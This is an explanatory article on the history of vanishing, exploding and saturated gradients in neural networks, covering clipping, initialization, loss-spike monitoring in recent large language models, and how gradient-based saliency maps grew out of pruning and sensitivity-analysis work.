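# Early saliency methods and the diagnosis of saturated and exploding gradients in deep networks

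## What are vanishing, exploding and saturated gradients, and what is a saliency map?

A neural network is a function that turns one list of numbers into another. For example, it may take the brightness of every pixel in a photograph and return a score for each kind of object that the photograph could show. The derivative of a score with respect to a pixel measures how much the score changes when the pixel gets slightly brighter. A gradient is a list of derivatives, one for each number that could change. A saliency map displays the sizes of the pixel derivatives as a picture, so that a viewer can see which parts of the photograph the score is most sensitive to. Training a network also relies on gradients. In a network with many stages, they may shrink almost to nothing (a vanishing gradient) or grow enormously (an exploding gradient), and from the early 1990s researchers came to see both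 as reasons why deep networks were hard to train.

### Layers, loss and backpropagation

Each stage of a network is a layer, which multiplies the incoming list of numbers by a matrix of weights and adds a second list, the biases. It then passes each resulting number through a fixed curve called an activation function. Each number that comes out is the activation of one unit. Without activation functions, all the layers together would reduce to one matrix multiplication.

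The sigmoid, σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)), is a flattened S-shaped curve that runs from 0 to 1. Its slope is σ(z)(1 − σ(z)), which peaks at 1/4 when z = 0 and falls towards zero on both sides. The hyperbolic tangent, or tanh, has a similar shape but runs from −1 to 1, and its slope is at most 1. The rectified linear unit, or ReLU, returns z when z is positive and 0 otherwise, so its slope is either 1 or 0.

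Writing φ for the activation function, W for weights and b for biases, a network of three layers with input x computes

a₁ = φ(W₁x + b₁), a₂ = φ(W₂a₁ + b₂), s = W₃a₂ + b₃.

The final list s holds one raw score, called a logit, for each class. The softmax function turns the logits into probabilities p by exponentiating each one and dividing by the sum of the exponentials. In an example from the textbook chapter *Softmax Regression*, logits of 1.0, 2.2 and 0.3 for cat, chicken and dog become probabilities of 0.21, 0.69 and 0.10. The loss measures how bad these probabilities are. For classification, it is usually minus the logarithm of the probability of the true class, which is about 0.37 if the picture shows a chicken and about 2.30 if it shows a dog.

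Training changes the weights a little at a time in whatever direction lowers the loss, which requires the derivative of the loss with respect to every weight. *Learning representations by back-propagating errors* (Rumelhart, Hinton and Williams, 1986) described the procedure that made this practical for networks with hidden layers, meaning layers between input and output. Backpropagation applies the chain rule backwards from the loss. Multiplying the row of derivatives of the loss with respect to the logits by W₃ gives the derivatives for the activations a₂. Multiplying each of those by the slope of the activation function at that unit, and then multiplying the resulting row by W₂, gives the derivatives for a₁. The derivative for any single weight takes little extra computation. It is the derivative that has reached the unit the weight feeds, times the activation that the weight multiplies.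 One backward sweep yields the derivatives for all the weights, however many there are, and takes a small constant multiple of the computation needed to run the network forwards, as *Automatic Differentiation*, from the same textbook, points out.

### Why long products shrink or blow up

The Jacobian of a layer is the table of all its derivatives, with the derivative of output i with respect to input j in row i and column j. For a layer with weights W it equals DW, where D is a diagonal matrix: the slopes of the activation function at the layer's units stand on the diagonal, with zeros everywhere else. By the chain rule, the Jacobian of the whole three-layer network, from input to logits, is

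J = W₃ D₂ W₂ D₁ W₁.

No D₃ appears because no curve is applied to the logits. Each row of J is the input gradient of one class, meaning the derivatives of that class's logit with respect to every input. Every extra layer adds another weight matrix and another set of slopes to the product. *Resurrecting the sigmoid in deep learning through dynamical isometry* (Pennington, Schoenholz and Ganguli, 2017) uses this product of D's and W's in its theory of how to initialize networks.

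Multiplying many factors together can make a gradient vanish or explode even when no single factor is extreme. In a chain of ten sigmoid units, one per layer and each with a weight of 1, the derivative of the last output with respect to the input is a product of ten slopes. Each slope is at most 0.25, so the derivative is at most 0.25¹⁰, or about 0.00000095. The actual value is smaller because a sigmoid's output is always positive, so every unit after the first receives a positive input, where the slope is below 0.25. With an input of 0, the derivative is about 0.0000004. In a chain of 50 linear units, each with a slope of 1 and a weight of 1.5, the derivative is 1.5⁵⁰, or about 640 million.

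In a real layer the factors are matrices, which can stretch a list of numbers in one direction while squashing it in another. Pascanu, Mikolov and Bengio (2012) analyzed this case in *On the difficulty of training Recurrent Neural Networks*. A recurrent network applies the same weights at every step of a sequence, so a hundred steps act like a hundred layers. The norm of a matrix is the most it can stretch any list of numbers. The norm of each step's Jacobian cannot exceed the norm of the weight matrix times the steepest slope of the activation function. If that product stays below 1, the gradient must vanish exponentially with the number of steps. The gradient can therefore explode only if the norm of the weight matrix is above 1 with tanh, or above 4 with the sigmoid. Even then it may not explode, because the units may be operating where their curves are flatter.

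For ordinary layers, the textbook chapter *Numerical Stability and Initialization* quantifies the effect. In a ReLU network 256 units wide with random weights, each layer multiplies the mean square of the gradient by half the width times the variance of the weights. Weights with a standard deviation of 0.01 give a factor of 0.0128 per layer, or roughly 10⁻¹⁷ over nine layers. A standard deviation of 1 gives a factor of 128 per layer, or roughly 10¹⁹ over nine, and simulated networks give the same orders of magnitude. A clothing-image classifier with ten hidden layers and the smaller initial weights still had 10 percent accuracy after ten passes through the data, no better than guessing among ten classes. The same classifier reached between 85 and 87 percent when its initial weights kept the factor close to 1.

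### Three gradients that are easy to confuse

"The gradient" of a network can refer to several derivatives, and at least three matter here: the derivative of the loss with respect to the weights, of the loss with respect to the hidden activations, and of a class score with respect to the input. For the first layer of the network above, they can be written as follows, where y is the list with a 1 at the true class and 0 elsewhere.

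| Gradient | Starts from | Passes back through | Extra factor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Loss, for activations a₁ | p − y | W₃ D₂ W₂ | none |
| Loss, for weights W₁ | p − y | W₃ D₂ W₂ D₁ | the input x |
| Logit of class c, for input x | 1 at class c, 0 elsewhere | W₃ D₂ W₂ D₁ W₁ | none |

All three contain W₃ D₂ W₂, the weights and slopes of the upper layers. If that product shrinks to nearly zero, all three shrink with it. Their other factors differ, however, and can matter a great deal.

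The extra factor in the weight gradient is the easiest to overlook. In the linear chain of 50 units, the derivative of the output with respect to the activation of the first unit is 1.5⁴⁹, about 425 million, while for the last unit it is 1, so the activation gradient explodes on its way back. But the derivative with respect to any one weight is the input times the other 49 weights, which is the same for every weight because the signal grows on the way forward by as much as the derivative grows on the way back. In the lecture slides *Parameter initialization*, Fleuret derives the same result for full layers with nearly linear activation functions. The variance of the activation gradients depends exponentially on the layer, but the variance of the weight gradients does not. McGreivy, in *Myths about exploding gradients*, found the pattern in a small experiment with a five-layer ReLU network.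 Scaling the initial weights by anything from 0.01 to 100 left the weight gradients about equally large in every layer, while the bias gradients, which lack the extra factor, vanished or exploded.

The cancellation depends on the activations being free to grow and shrink. In the sigmoid chain, each unit outputs about 0.6 at every depth, so nothing offsets the shrinking product and the weight gradients vanish too. Tanh units cap their outputs at 1, and McGreivy saw the weight gradients explode in a ten-layer tanh network with large initial weights. These are a blogger's experiments on an untrained network, but the algebra supports them.

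The other difference is the starting row. *Softmax Regression* shows that the derivative of the loss with respect to the logits is p − y, the prediction minus the truth. For the chicken with a probability of 0.69, that row is (0.21, −0.31, 0.10). If we raise the bias of the chicken logit by 10, the probability of chicken climbs to about 0.99998, the largest entry of p − y shrinks to about 0.00002 in magnitude, and the loss gradients for that picture shrink about 15,000-fold at every layer. They should be this small, because the prediction is right and there is little to correct. The input gradient of the chicken logit doesn't change, because it is a row of W₃ D₂ W₂ D₁ W₁, which doesn't include the bias b₃. A correct and confident prediction makes the loss gradient small only through p − y, which is not a factor in the gradient of a logit.

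The gradient of the probability behaves differently, because the derivative of the chicken probability with respect to its own logit is p(1 − p), which also approaches zero as p approaches 1. It therefore matters whether a saliency map uses scores from before or after the softmax.

### Saturated units and saturated outputs

A hidden unit is saturated when its input falls on a flat part of its activation function, so almost no gradient passes through it. At z = 10, the slope of the sigmoid is about 0.000045. A ReLU with a negative z has a slope of exactly zero. In the Jacobian product, saturation appears as an entry near zero on the diagonal of D.

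An output is saturated when it has stopped responding to an input on which it depends. *Learning Important Features Through Propagating Activation Differences* (Shrikumar, Greenside and Kundaje, 2017) gives a simple example in which the output rises with the sum of two inputs until the sum reaches 1, then stays constant. When both inputs equal 1, the gradient for each is zero, although setting both to 0 would reduce the output from 1 to 0. The output is saturated here because a ReLU inside the network is saturated, but a network can have many saturated units and still have an output that responds to its inputs through the others.

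Saturated units hinder training because the gradient for their incoming weights is multiplied by the unit's near-zero slope, so those weights barely change even when the prediction is wrong. A saturated output need not hinder training, because it may be flat on examples the network already gets right while other examples still provide gradients.

### The basic saliency map

The saliency method that textbooks now teach first comes from *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks* (Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman, 2013). It takes a trained network, an image and a class. One forward pass computes the logit of the class, and one backward pass computes the derivative of that logit with respect to every pixel value, without changing the weights. A pixel's saliency is the absolute value of its derivative or, in a colour image, the largest absolute value across its three colour channels. The saliency map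 is an image-shaped grid of these values, one for each pixel.

Simonyan and colleagues justified the recipe with a simpler model, in which the score is a weighted sum of the pixels and the size of each weight is a fair measure of how much its pixel counts. Close to a particular image, a deep network behaves approximately like a weighted sum, though it is nothing like one overall, and the weights of that approximation are the input gradient. A high value in the map means that a small change to that pixel would change the score a lot. The map therefore measures sensitivity near the image, which is weaker than an attribution, a score for how much each input contributed to the output. In the miniature network of Shrikumar and colleagues, for example, the map would be blank for two inputs that together account for the whole output.

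Even good textbooks confuse the gradient of the loss with the gradient of the class score. The chapter *Saliency Maps* describes the method as the gradient of the loss with respect to the pixels, but then gives the formula for the gradient of the class score. The loss gradient at the input is a weighted sum of the input gradients of all the logits, with weights p − y. It shrinks as the prediction improves, and rescaling it does not turn it into the map for one class.

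Computing a saliency map takes the same backward pass as training, continued one step further, to the input. The pass multiplies together the same weights and slopes whose product makes gradients vanish or explode. But people working on quite different problems can arrive at the same derivative, so the shared formula does not by itself show that saliency maps grew out of the effort to understand why deep networks would not train.

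## How did researchers find out that gradients made deep networks hard to train?

By 1991 researchers could train recurrent networks with backpropagation, but the networks rarely learned to use an input from many steps earlier. In his diploma thesis at the Technical University of Munich, *Untersuchungen zu dynamischen neuronalen Netzen*, Hochreiter (1991) looked for the cause in the error signal, the derivative that backpropagation carries from the output back to each unit.

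### The flow of error through time

Hochreiter described two opposite symptoms. Networks took extremely long to learn that an early input mattered. But when some weights stayed fixed during training, the others often grew until the computer's floating-point numbers overflowed. A smaller learning rate, which shortens the step at each update, only postponed the overflow. In small linear examples, he traced the growth to loops in the network. Each trip around a loop multiplies the error signal by the loop's weights, so the signal grows without limit if the product of those weights has an absolute value greater than 1.

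For larger networks, Hochreiter calculated how strongly an error signal at an output unit affects the error signal u steps earlier at another unit. This effect is a sum over all the paths between the two units, and each path contributes a product of u weights and u slopes. He estimated its size using average slopes and weights. In his trials the sigmoid units' outputs mostly stayed between 0.2 and 0.8, where the average slope is 0.22, and his initial weights had an average size of 0.1. Each step therefore multiplies a path's contribution by about 0.022. A network with more units has more paths, but their signs are effectively random, so the contributions largely cancel and the sum grows only with the square root of the number of paths. For 16 units, his formula gives about 5 × 10⁻¹⁰ after nine steps. With weights ten times larger it gives about 0.5, but he cautioned that such weights often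 push the units' outputs towards 0 or 1, where the slopes are smaller than he had assumed.

Hochreiter made this estimate on paper and did not record the error signals inside trained networks, but it accounts for both symptoms. The product shrinks or grows exponentially with the number of steps, so it is hard to keep near 1. Weights barely change when the product is tiny, and every update overshoots when it is huge. A network with small initial weights starts with a tiny product, so it takes a long time to learn anything about the distant past.

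Hochreiter proposed two solutions. The first was to shorten the sequence by leaving out every input that a second network could already predict. The second was to build memory units through which error flows at a constant size. In 1997, he and his supervisor, Schmidhuber, developed the second idea into the long short-term memory network, or LSTM. Its memory units are linear and feed back to themselves with a weight of exactly 1, while learned gates control what enters and leaves.

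### Why reliable memory makes gradients vanish

Bengio, Simard and Frasconi (1994) showed in *Learning Long-Term Dependencies with Gradient Descent is Difficult* that, in a large class of ordinary recurrent networks, the weights that store information reliably also make the gradient vanish. Better weights therefore can't solve the problem in these networks, which Hochreiter's numbers had not established.

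They wanted a network that could hold a piece of information for any length of time, ignore noise, and learn to do so in reasonable time. Their test was to classify a sequence by its first few values when all the later values are noise. They reduced the network to a single tanh unit that feeds its output back to itself with a weight w. When w is above 1, the unit has two resting states, one positive and one negative, so its sign can store one bit. The first three inputs were trainable, and training had to adjust them until they pushed the unit into the correct state. Backpropagation could not train a larger network to supply these three values if it could not tune them directly.

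The researchers measured how often training succeeded. With sequences of 20 steps and 18 runs per setting, success became very unlikely when the noise was strong or the initial w was small. In a second experiment, with w starting at 1.25, success became rare as the sequences grew longer.

Bengio and colleagues reasoned that if noise is not to erase a stored bit, the effect of a small push to the unit's state has to fade over the following steps. The derivative of a later state with respect to an earlier one measures that effect, so it also shrinks, exponentially with time. They proved this for any network that stores information by staying close to a stable resting state, within the region where every step shrinks small differences. Outside that region, small differences grow, and noise can move the state to the wrong resting state.

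In the one-unit network, a larger w makes the memory sturdier but the gradient much smaller. With w = 1.25, the unit rests at an output of ±0.71 and withstands a steady opposing input of up to about 0.08. Each step multiplies a small push by 0.62, which leaves about 0.00007 of it after 20 steps. With w = 2, the unit withstands an opposing input of up to about 0.53, but each step multiplies a push by 0.17, which leaves about 3 × 10⁻¹⁶ of it after 20 steps.

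The theorem is firmer evidence than the experiments, because noise may have erased the bit in some of the failed runs. The runs with longer sequences used noise with a variance of 0.2, so a typical noise value was about 0.45, well above the largest steady input that a unit with w = 1.25 can withstand.

The gradient for a recurrent weight is a sum with one term for each time step. Only the terms for distant steps vanish, so the whole gradient doesn't have to be small. The weight updates then depend mostly on recent inputs, even if the network would do much better by also using older ones.

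Bengio and colleagues also compared backpropagation with other ways of searching for weights. Simulated annealing, a random search that sometimes accepts a worse solution, did well on all three test problems but needed about ten times as much training. Plain backpropagation and two variants that adjust each step to the curvature of the loss got worse as the sequences lengthened. Their proof does not cover a unit like the LSTM's, whose self-connection has a weight of exactly 1 and so neither shrinks nor amplifies a change in its value. They also left the case of chaotic networks open. They suggested that deep feedforward networks might have related problems, since each time step in a recurrent network acts like a layer.

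### Cliffs in the loss, and gradient clipping

Pascanu and colleagues, again including Bengio, gave exploding gradients as much attention as vanishing ones. Their paper states its general condition for explosion in terms of the largest eigenvalue of the recurrent weight matrix, but the proof's inequality uses the matrix's norm, which can be larger. The eigenvalue is enough to predict explosion only when the network is linear and the gradient passes through many steps.

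To see how exploding gradients affect training, Pascanu and colleagues ran a network with one sigmoid unit for 50 steps and plotted the error across values of its weight and bias. Most of the surface slopes gently, but a steep wall runs through it. A linear version shows why. Its state after t steps is x₀wᵗ, where x₀ is the starting value. The derivative with respect to w is t·x₀·wᵗ⁻¹ and the second derivative is t(t − 1)·x₀·wᵗ⁻², so when w is above 1, the slope and the curvature explode together. They conjectured that the same happens in larger networks. The length of a training step is proportional to the gradient, so a single step at the wall can move the weights far from the region that earlier training had found.

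Their remedy, gradient clipping, caps the length of the step and keeps its direction. The program computes the norm of the loss gradient for all the weights together and, if the norm exceeds a threshold, multiplies the gradient by the threshold divided by the norm. With a threshold of 1 and a norm of 50, for example, it divides every component by 50. Mikolov, one of the authors, had earlier clipped components one at a time. They recommended choosing the threshold from the average norm over many updates, and found that training was not very sensitive to the choice.

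On Nottingham, a dataset of polyphonic music, gradient clipping lowered the test error from 3.80 to 3.48 and the training error from 3.67 to 3.21, measured as negative log-likelihood per time step. Since the training error also fell, clipping seems to have fixed an optimization problem rather than overfitting.

Clipping cannot enlarge a gradient that has vanished. When a network had to report the order of two symbols in a long sequence, training with clipping failed once sequences passed 20 steps, as did plain gradient descent. Pascanu and colleagues then added a penalty for every step at which the error signal changed in size as it passed backward through the network. With clipping and the penalty together, the network succeeded in every run on sequences of up to 200 steps, and a network trained on sequences of 50 to 200 steps also handled sequences up to twice as long.

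In justifying this penalty, they came close to the idea behind a saliency map. The product of Jacobians that carries error back through time is also a factor in the derivative of the error with respect to each earlier input. Increasing the product makes the network more sensitive to all its earlier inputs, including irrelevant ones it has not yet learned to ignore. This may temporarily raise the error. They used the derivative only for this argument and did not compute or display it for any sequence.

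Small gradients are hard to interpret. *Natural Language Understanding with Distributed Representation* (2015), a set of lecture notes, points out that exploding gradients are easy to detect from the norm of the weight gradient, but vanishing gradients are not. If the derivative of a prediction with respect to an earlier input is close to zero, the network may have badly set weights or the correct prediction may not depend on that input, and the derivative alone is not enough to tell which.

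### Saturation and shrinking variance in feedforward networks

Until 2006, researchers had mostly failed to train deep feedforward networks. The methods that then worked relied on new ways of setting the initial weights, especially unsupervised pre-training, which first trains the layers on unlabelled data. In *Understanding the difficulty of training deep feedforward neural networks*, Glorot and Bengio (2010) diagnosed what went wrong without these methods.

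They trained networks with one to five hidden layers of 1,000 units each, a softmax output, and the negative log-probability of the correct class as the loss. Each update used ten images, and they tuned the learning rate separately for each kind of network. Their main dataset, Shapeset-3×2, was a program that generated an endless supply of 32-by-32-pixel images of one or two shapes (triangles, parallelograms or ellipses) in nine classes, so a failure to learn could hardly come from overfitting. They also used the handwritten digits of MNIST, the small photographs of CIFAR-10, and a shrunken ten-class version of ImageNet. They tried the sigmoid, tanh and softsign activation functions. The softsign, x/(1 + |x|), resembles tanh but flattens much more gradually.

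During training, Glorot and Bengio (2010) repeatedly passed the same 300 test images through the network and recorded the mean and spread of each layer's activations. In a sigmoid network with four hidden layers, the top hidden layer's activations fell almost at once to 0, where the sigmoid is flat. They stayed there until around epoch 100, then slowly recovered as the first hidden layer began to saturate. With five hidden layers, the top hidden layer never recovered.

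Glorot and Bengio hypothesized that the top layer collapses because the lower layers initially compute a nearly random transformation of the image, which is of little use for classification. The output layer learns faster by adjusting its biases, and the signal from below only disturbs its predictions, so training pushes that signal towards 0. An output of 0 is harmless for a tanh unit, whose slope is steepest there, but a sigmoid unit outputs 0 only when it is saturated. A saturated top layer then blocks the gradient that the lower layers need to learn useful features. Sigmoid networks that started from unsupervised pre-training did not show the collapse, which fits the hypothesis.

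Tanh networks had a different problem, in which the hidden layers saturated one after another, starting with the first. Glorot and Bengio could not explain why. In softsign networks, all the layers changed together, and many units settled at outputs with magnitudes between 0.6 and 0.8, where the curve bends but is not yet flat.

They next worked out what happens to the size of signals and gradients before training begins. Consider a layer with n_in inputs and n_out outputs, whose weights are independent random numbers with mean 0 and variance Var(W), and suppose the units operate near 0, where tanh is almost a straight line with slope 1. Each output is then a sum of n_in independent terms, so on the way forward

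variance of outputs = n_in · Var(W) · variance of inputs.

On the way back, the error signal at each input collects n_out terms, so

variance of gradient at inputs = n_out · Var(W) · variance of gradient at outputs.

To keep both variances steady, Var(W) would have to equal both 1/n_in and 1/n_out, which is possible only if the layer has as many inputs as outputs. Glorot and Bengio compromised on Var(W) = 2/(n_in + n_out). A uniform distribution between −r and r has a variance of r²/3, so their "normalized initialization" draws each weight uniformly from the range ±√(6/(n_in + n_out)). At the time, researchers usually drew weights uniformly from ±1/√n_in. This gives the weights a variance of 1/(3n_in), so in a network with layers of equal width, both variances fall to a third at each layer and to 1/243 after five layers.

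Histograms of the gradients in an untrained tanh network agreed with the calculation. The activation gradients shrank from the top layer down with the usual weights, as Bradley had found in a 2009 doctoral thesis, but not with the normalized weights. Glorot and Bengio were at first puzzled that the weight gradients were about equally large in every layer under both schemes. This follows from their equations, in which growing and shrinking factors cancel, as they also do in Fleuret's derivation.

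They also measured the singular values of each layer's Jacobian, which are the factors by which the layer stretches or squashes signals in different directions. The average was about 0.8 with the normalized weights and about 0.5 with the usual ones, close to what random-matrix theory predicts. A large square random matrix that preserves variance still squashes more directions than it stretches, and its average singular value is about 0.85. Cutting the variance of the weights to a third lowers that average to about 0.49.

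The test errors, in percent and for networks with five hidden layers, were as follows.

| Activation function | Initial weights | Shapeset | MNIST | CIFAR-10 | Small ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sigmoid | usual | 82.61 | 2.21 | 57.28 | 70.66 |
| Tanh | usual | 27.15 | 1.76 | 55.90 | 70.58 |
| Tanh | normalized | 15.60 | 1.64 | 52.92 | 68.57 |
| Softsign | usual | 16.27 | 1.64 | 55.78 | 69.14 |
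| Softsign | normalized | 16.06 | 1.72 | 53.80 | 68.13 |

The fall in tanh's error on Shapeset from 27.15 to 15.60 percent is strong evidence that the scale of the initial weights matters, because little else differed between the two networks. It is weaker evidence that vanishing gradients were the whole reason, because the shrinkage of the activation gradients reversed very quickly once training began, and the softsign reached almost the same error with the usual weights. Saturation during training probably caused much of the extra error on Shapeset, as Glorot and Bengio suggested. The gains on the other three datasets were modest.

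Glorot and Bengio used histograms, variances and singular values. Each of these summarizes many units, and usually many images, in a few numbers per layer, which they could track during training. They recommended monitoring activations and gradients this way to find out why a deep network fails to learn. They published no saliency maps, which each describe a single image and class, and each Jacobian they examined covered only one layer. The theory of the Jacobian of a whole network came later.

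### Monitoring large models in 2025 and 2026

Developers of large language models still log and clip the gradient norm. They mostly watch for loss spikes, which are sudden jumps in the training loss that may pass in a few steps or ruin the run. *Mechanism-Aligned Observability for Training Instability of Large Language Models* (Huang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports that training systems commonly record the norms of gradients and weights, and that the largest projects also measure the attention layers, through which each word draws information from other words.

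*K2-Horizon* (2026), the technical report on a family of open language models, examines in unusual detail whether the gradient norm can predict loss spikes. Its largest model has 375 billion parameters. The team clipped gradients at a threshold of 1.0, which affected about 1.5 percent of steps in the first phase of training and 0.5 percent in the second. When the logarithm of the norm before clipping rose by one standard deviation over the previous ten steps, the odds of a spike were 1.9 times as high in the first phase and 1.8 times as high in the second. Rises 11 to 100 steps before a spike had no measurable predictive value, and the rise in the last ten steps may have been part of the spike itself.

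The team therefore relied on the loss. Every 30 minutes, a program checked the recent losses and restarted training from a saved copy of the model if ten consecutive values were all above 0.97 and at least one was above 1.2. The run had to go back further than the latest copy 40 times, 35 of them after a spike. Near step 200,520, training restarted from the same copy more than 40 times before an engineer got it past the trouble by rolling back to an earlier one.

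Definitions of a spike in the gradient norm vary. *CAST* (2026), which proposes a new clipping method, counts both norms above 1 and norms more than twice the median of the previous 100 steps. It uses "input gradient" to mean the gradient that enters the clipping procedure, which is the gradient with respect to the weights, not the network's input.

Controls on attention scores address a newer form of saturation. An attention layer computes a query and a key for each word, multiplies each query by the keys to get scores, and turns the scores into weights with a softmax. If one score far exceeds the others, the softmax saturates and passes back almost no gradient. *Muon Outperforms Adam in Tail-End Associative Memory Learning* (2025) describes how the largest score grows steadily during training and leads to overly peaked attention and gradient spikes. The developers of Kimi K2, a Chinese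 open-weight model, responded with a procedure called QK-Clip. When the largest score in an attention head (one of several parallel attention computations in a layer) exceeds a limit, QK-Clip scales down the weights that produce the queries and keys. Huang and colleagues relay the developers' report that Kimi K2 trained on 15.5 trillion tokens, or pieces of text, without a loss spike. *Motif 3* (2026), a report on another large model, describes the same control, with a check every ten steps and a limit of 100, later raised to 200 for long texts.

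Experiments partly support the method. *One QK Channel, Many Sources* (2026) studies training collapse in low-precision arithmetic and compares different responses to the same alarm at the same step. Clipping the query and key weights rescued both test runs, which ended with losses of 3.67 and 3.70. When only the softmax computation was changed, one run stayed stuck at a loss of 6.45 and the other collapsed, with a loss of 8.07. But *Musec* (2026) found that an optimizer with QK-Clip still oscillated at a high learning rate. Large scores are also not harmful in themselves. *MUON-RT Reusing the Teacher's Trajectory for Momentum-Free Muon for LLM Self-Distillation* (2026) reports scores of about 4,800 in Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a working released model, and they hardly changed during further training.

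Loss spikes can also arise without a long product of Jacobians. *Large Language Models as Nonlinear Dynamical Systems* (2026) uses a model with only two weights and the loss (w₁w₂ − 1)²/2. Its minima form the floor of a curved valley, and the curvature across the floor is w₁² + w₂². If the learning rate times this curvature exceeds 2, each step overshoots the floor by more than the last and the loss shoots up, without any depth being involved. It is still unknown whether spikes in large models arise this way. *The Role of Quantization in Loss Spikes* (2026) notes that the common remedies can steady training without revealing the mechanism responsible.

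When the mechanism behind a training failure is known, a more specific measurement can give earlier warning than the gradient norm. Huang and colleagues reduced the numerical precision of one part of the backward pass in a model with 8 billion parameters. They periodically computed the singular values of the change in the query and key weights since the previous check. In one run, these values diverged from those of a healthy run about 4,000 steps before the loss began to rise, while both the loss and the gradient norm were still falling. However, they knew where to look because they had introduced the fault themselves, and engineers seldom know this in a real training run.

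## Where did gradient-based saliency maps come from?

The researchers who diagnosed training problems started from networks that failed to learn, while the people who developed saliency scores mostly had a working network and wanted to know which parts they could remove. A network with too many weights for its training data tends to fit the examples without learning a rule that applies to new ones, and every surplus weight adds computing time.

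### The cost of deleting a unit or a weight

In 1989, Mozer and Smolensky, in *Skeletonization*, defined the relevance of a unit as the error of the network without the unit minus the error with it. Measuring this directly takes a pass through the training set for every unit, so they looked for a shortcut. They imagined a gate α on each unit's output. With α = 1 the unit works normally, and with α = 0 it is gone. The relevance is the rise in the error E as α goes from 1 to 0, which they estimated from the slope at the starting point:

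relevance of unit i ≈ −∂E/∂αᵢ, taken at αᵢ = 1.

A backward pass gives this derivative for every unit, including the inputs. By the chain rule, the derivative for a unit equals the unit's activation times the derivative of the error with respect to that activation. For an input unit, the estimate is therefore minus the input's value times the derivative of the error with respect to that input.

Weight size would have been a simpler but poor guide to a unit's relevance. In one test, one input was enough to predict the output, and three others had correlations with the output of 0.6, 0.2 and 0. The trained weights followed the correlations, at 3.15 for the sufficient input and 1.23, 0.83 and −0.01 for the others. The estimated relevance was 0.46 for the sufficient input and at most 0.03 in magnitude for the others. Mozer and Smolensky also pointed out that a unit with large outgoing weights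 may have little influence if the units it feeds are near saturation.

Mozer and Smolensky ran into a shrinking gradient that had nothing to do with depth. They trained their networks on the squared error, whose derivative shrinks as the output approaches its target, much as p − y does in a classifier. One network had to switch its output on when inputs A and B were both on or when all four inputs were off. One hidden unit learned the rule about A and B, and the other learned the exception. The squared error gave the rule unit a relevance of 0.029 and the exception unit 0.033. This order was wrong, because the rule unit accounted for 15 of the 16 cases. The network had learned the exception last, so that one case supplied most of the remaining error and dominated the derivative. Mozer and Smolensky then measured relevance with the absolute error, whose derivative does not shrink near the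 target, and got 1.49 for the rule unit and 0.17 for the exception unit.

Their aims were better generalization, faster learning and networks simple enough to describe by rules. These aims included overcoming training problems. They trained a network with four hidden units to output one of four inputs, chosen by two control inputs. It failed in 17 percent of runs, which they attributed to local minima. Networks that started with eight hidden units and lost the four least relevant ones never failed. The extra units got these networks past the local minima, and the relevance scores determined which units to delete after learning had succeeded.

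The word "saliency" comes from a neighbouring project at AT&T Bell Laboratories. Le Cun, Denker and Solla, in *Optimal Brain Damage*, published in 1990, defined the saliency of a single weight as the change in the training error caused by deleting it. To avoid testing thousands of weights one by one, they approximated the error near the trained weights by a Taylor expansion. If each weight uᵢ changes by δuᵢ, the error changes by

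δE = Σ gᵢ δuᵢ + ½ Σ hᵢᵢ δuᵢ² + cross terms + higher terms,

where gᵢ is the first derivative of the error with respect to the weight and hᵢᵢ the second. Training has brought the error to a minimum, where every gᵢ is zero. Le Cun and colleagues also dropped the cross terms and the higher terms. Deleting the weight uₖ means changing it by −uₖ, so its saliency is

sₖ = hₖₖ uₖ² / 2.

The original saliency formula thus has no gradient term, because successful training brings the gradient to zero. Mozer and Smolensky's estimate was vulnerable to the same problem. Multiplying a unit's output by α is equivalent to multiplying all its outgoing weights by α, so at an exact minimum of the squared error, every unit's relevance, measured on that error, would be zero.

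Le Cun and colleagues tried the method on a network with 2,578 adjustable weights that read handwritten and printed digits. The formula predicted the rise in error well until they had deleted about 800 weights. With retraining, they could delete about 1,500, or 60 percent, and performance stayed almost the same. They also charted the saliency of all 10,000 weights in an earlier digit network, much as a saliency map shows the saliency of pixels. Studying the charts by eye, they were surprised to find that they could remove a whole layer. This multiplied the squared error on the training set by ten, but classification errors on the test set fell slightly.

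*Optimal Brain Damage* provides the clearest documented link between saliency and research on training. It computes second derivatives with a backward pass much like backpropagation. Le Cun had derived this procedure in his 1987 doctoral thesis, where it led to a faster form of backpropagation. *Optimal Brain Damage* used it to prune networks, not to find out why a network was learning badly.

The approximation had weaknesses. Hassibi and Stork (1992), in *Second order derivatives for network pruning*, kept the cross terms and reported that *Optimal Brain Damage* often removed the wrong weights. Saturation was another weakness, as the formula for a network with one hidden layer of tanh units and a linear output makes plain. Gorodkin, Hansen and colleagues (1997), in *Universal Distribution of Saliencies for Pruning in Layered Neural Networks*, wrote the saliency of the weight wᵢⱼ from input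 j to hidden unit i as

sᵢⱼ = ½ wᵢⱼ² Wᵢ² × the average over examples of (1 − tanh² hᵢ)² xⱼ²,

where Wᵢ is the weight from the hidden unit to the output and hᵢ is the unit's total input. The factor 1 − tanh² hᵢ is the slope of the tanh curve. If the unit is saturated on every example, all its incoming weights look worthless. In their experiments, which used a tanh output unit, Gorodkin and colleagues set the targets at ±0.9 and not ±1, because saturation would have spoiled the second-order approximation. They knew about saturation and regarded it as a source of error in the saliencies.

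### Small changes to the inputs

In the 1990s, researchers used sensitivity analysis to decide which measurements to collect, a choice that pruning weights does not settle. Sensitivity analysis measures how much the outputs change when one input changes slightly. At Hitachi, Takenaga, Abe and colleagues used it in *Optimal Input Selection of Neural Networks by Sensitivity Analysis* (1990) to drop redundant inputs from image-recognition networks without lowering the recognition rate. A 1991 article for programmers, *Neural Nets Tell Why*, included C code that added a small amount to each input in turn and recomputed the outputs. If a small change to an input made a drastic difference, that input was a possible key factor in the current outcome. This procedure estimates the input gradient numerically, and its purpose was to explain a single output.

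Zurada (1993), in *Neural Networks Modeling for Yield Enhancement in Semiconductor Manufacturing*, computed the derivatives exactly. The project modelled the production of gallium arsenide chips from measurements at successive stages, and the team wanted to discard measurements that the models didn't need. In a paper attached to the project's report, Zurada, Malinowski and Cloete wrote the sensitivities of all outputs to all inputs as one matrix:

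S = O′ W Y′ V.

V and W are the weight matrices of the hidden and output layers, and Y′ and O′ are diagonal matrices of activation slopes. In the earlier notation for Jacobians, this is D₂ W₂ D₁ W₁, the input-output Jacobian of a network with one hidden layer and an activation function on its outputs. The matrix varies between training examples because the slopes depend on each unit's input. The three researchers averaged the squared entries over the training set, and also tried the average absolute value and the maximum. They then scored each input by its largest average sensitivity across the outputs, sorted the scores, found the largest gap between neighbouring scores and dropped every input below it.

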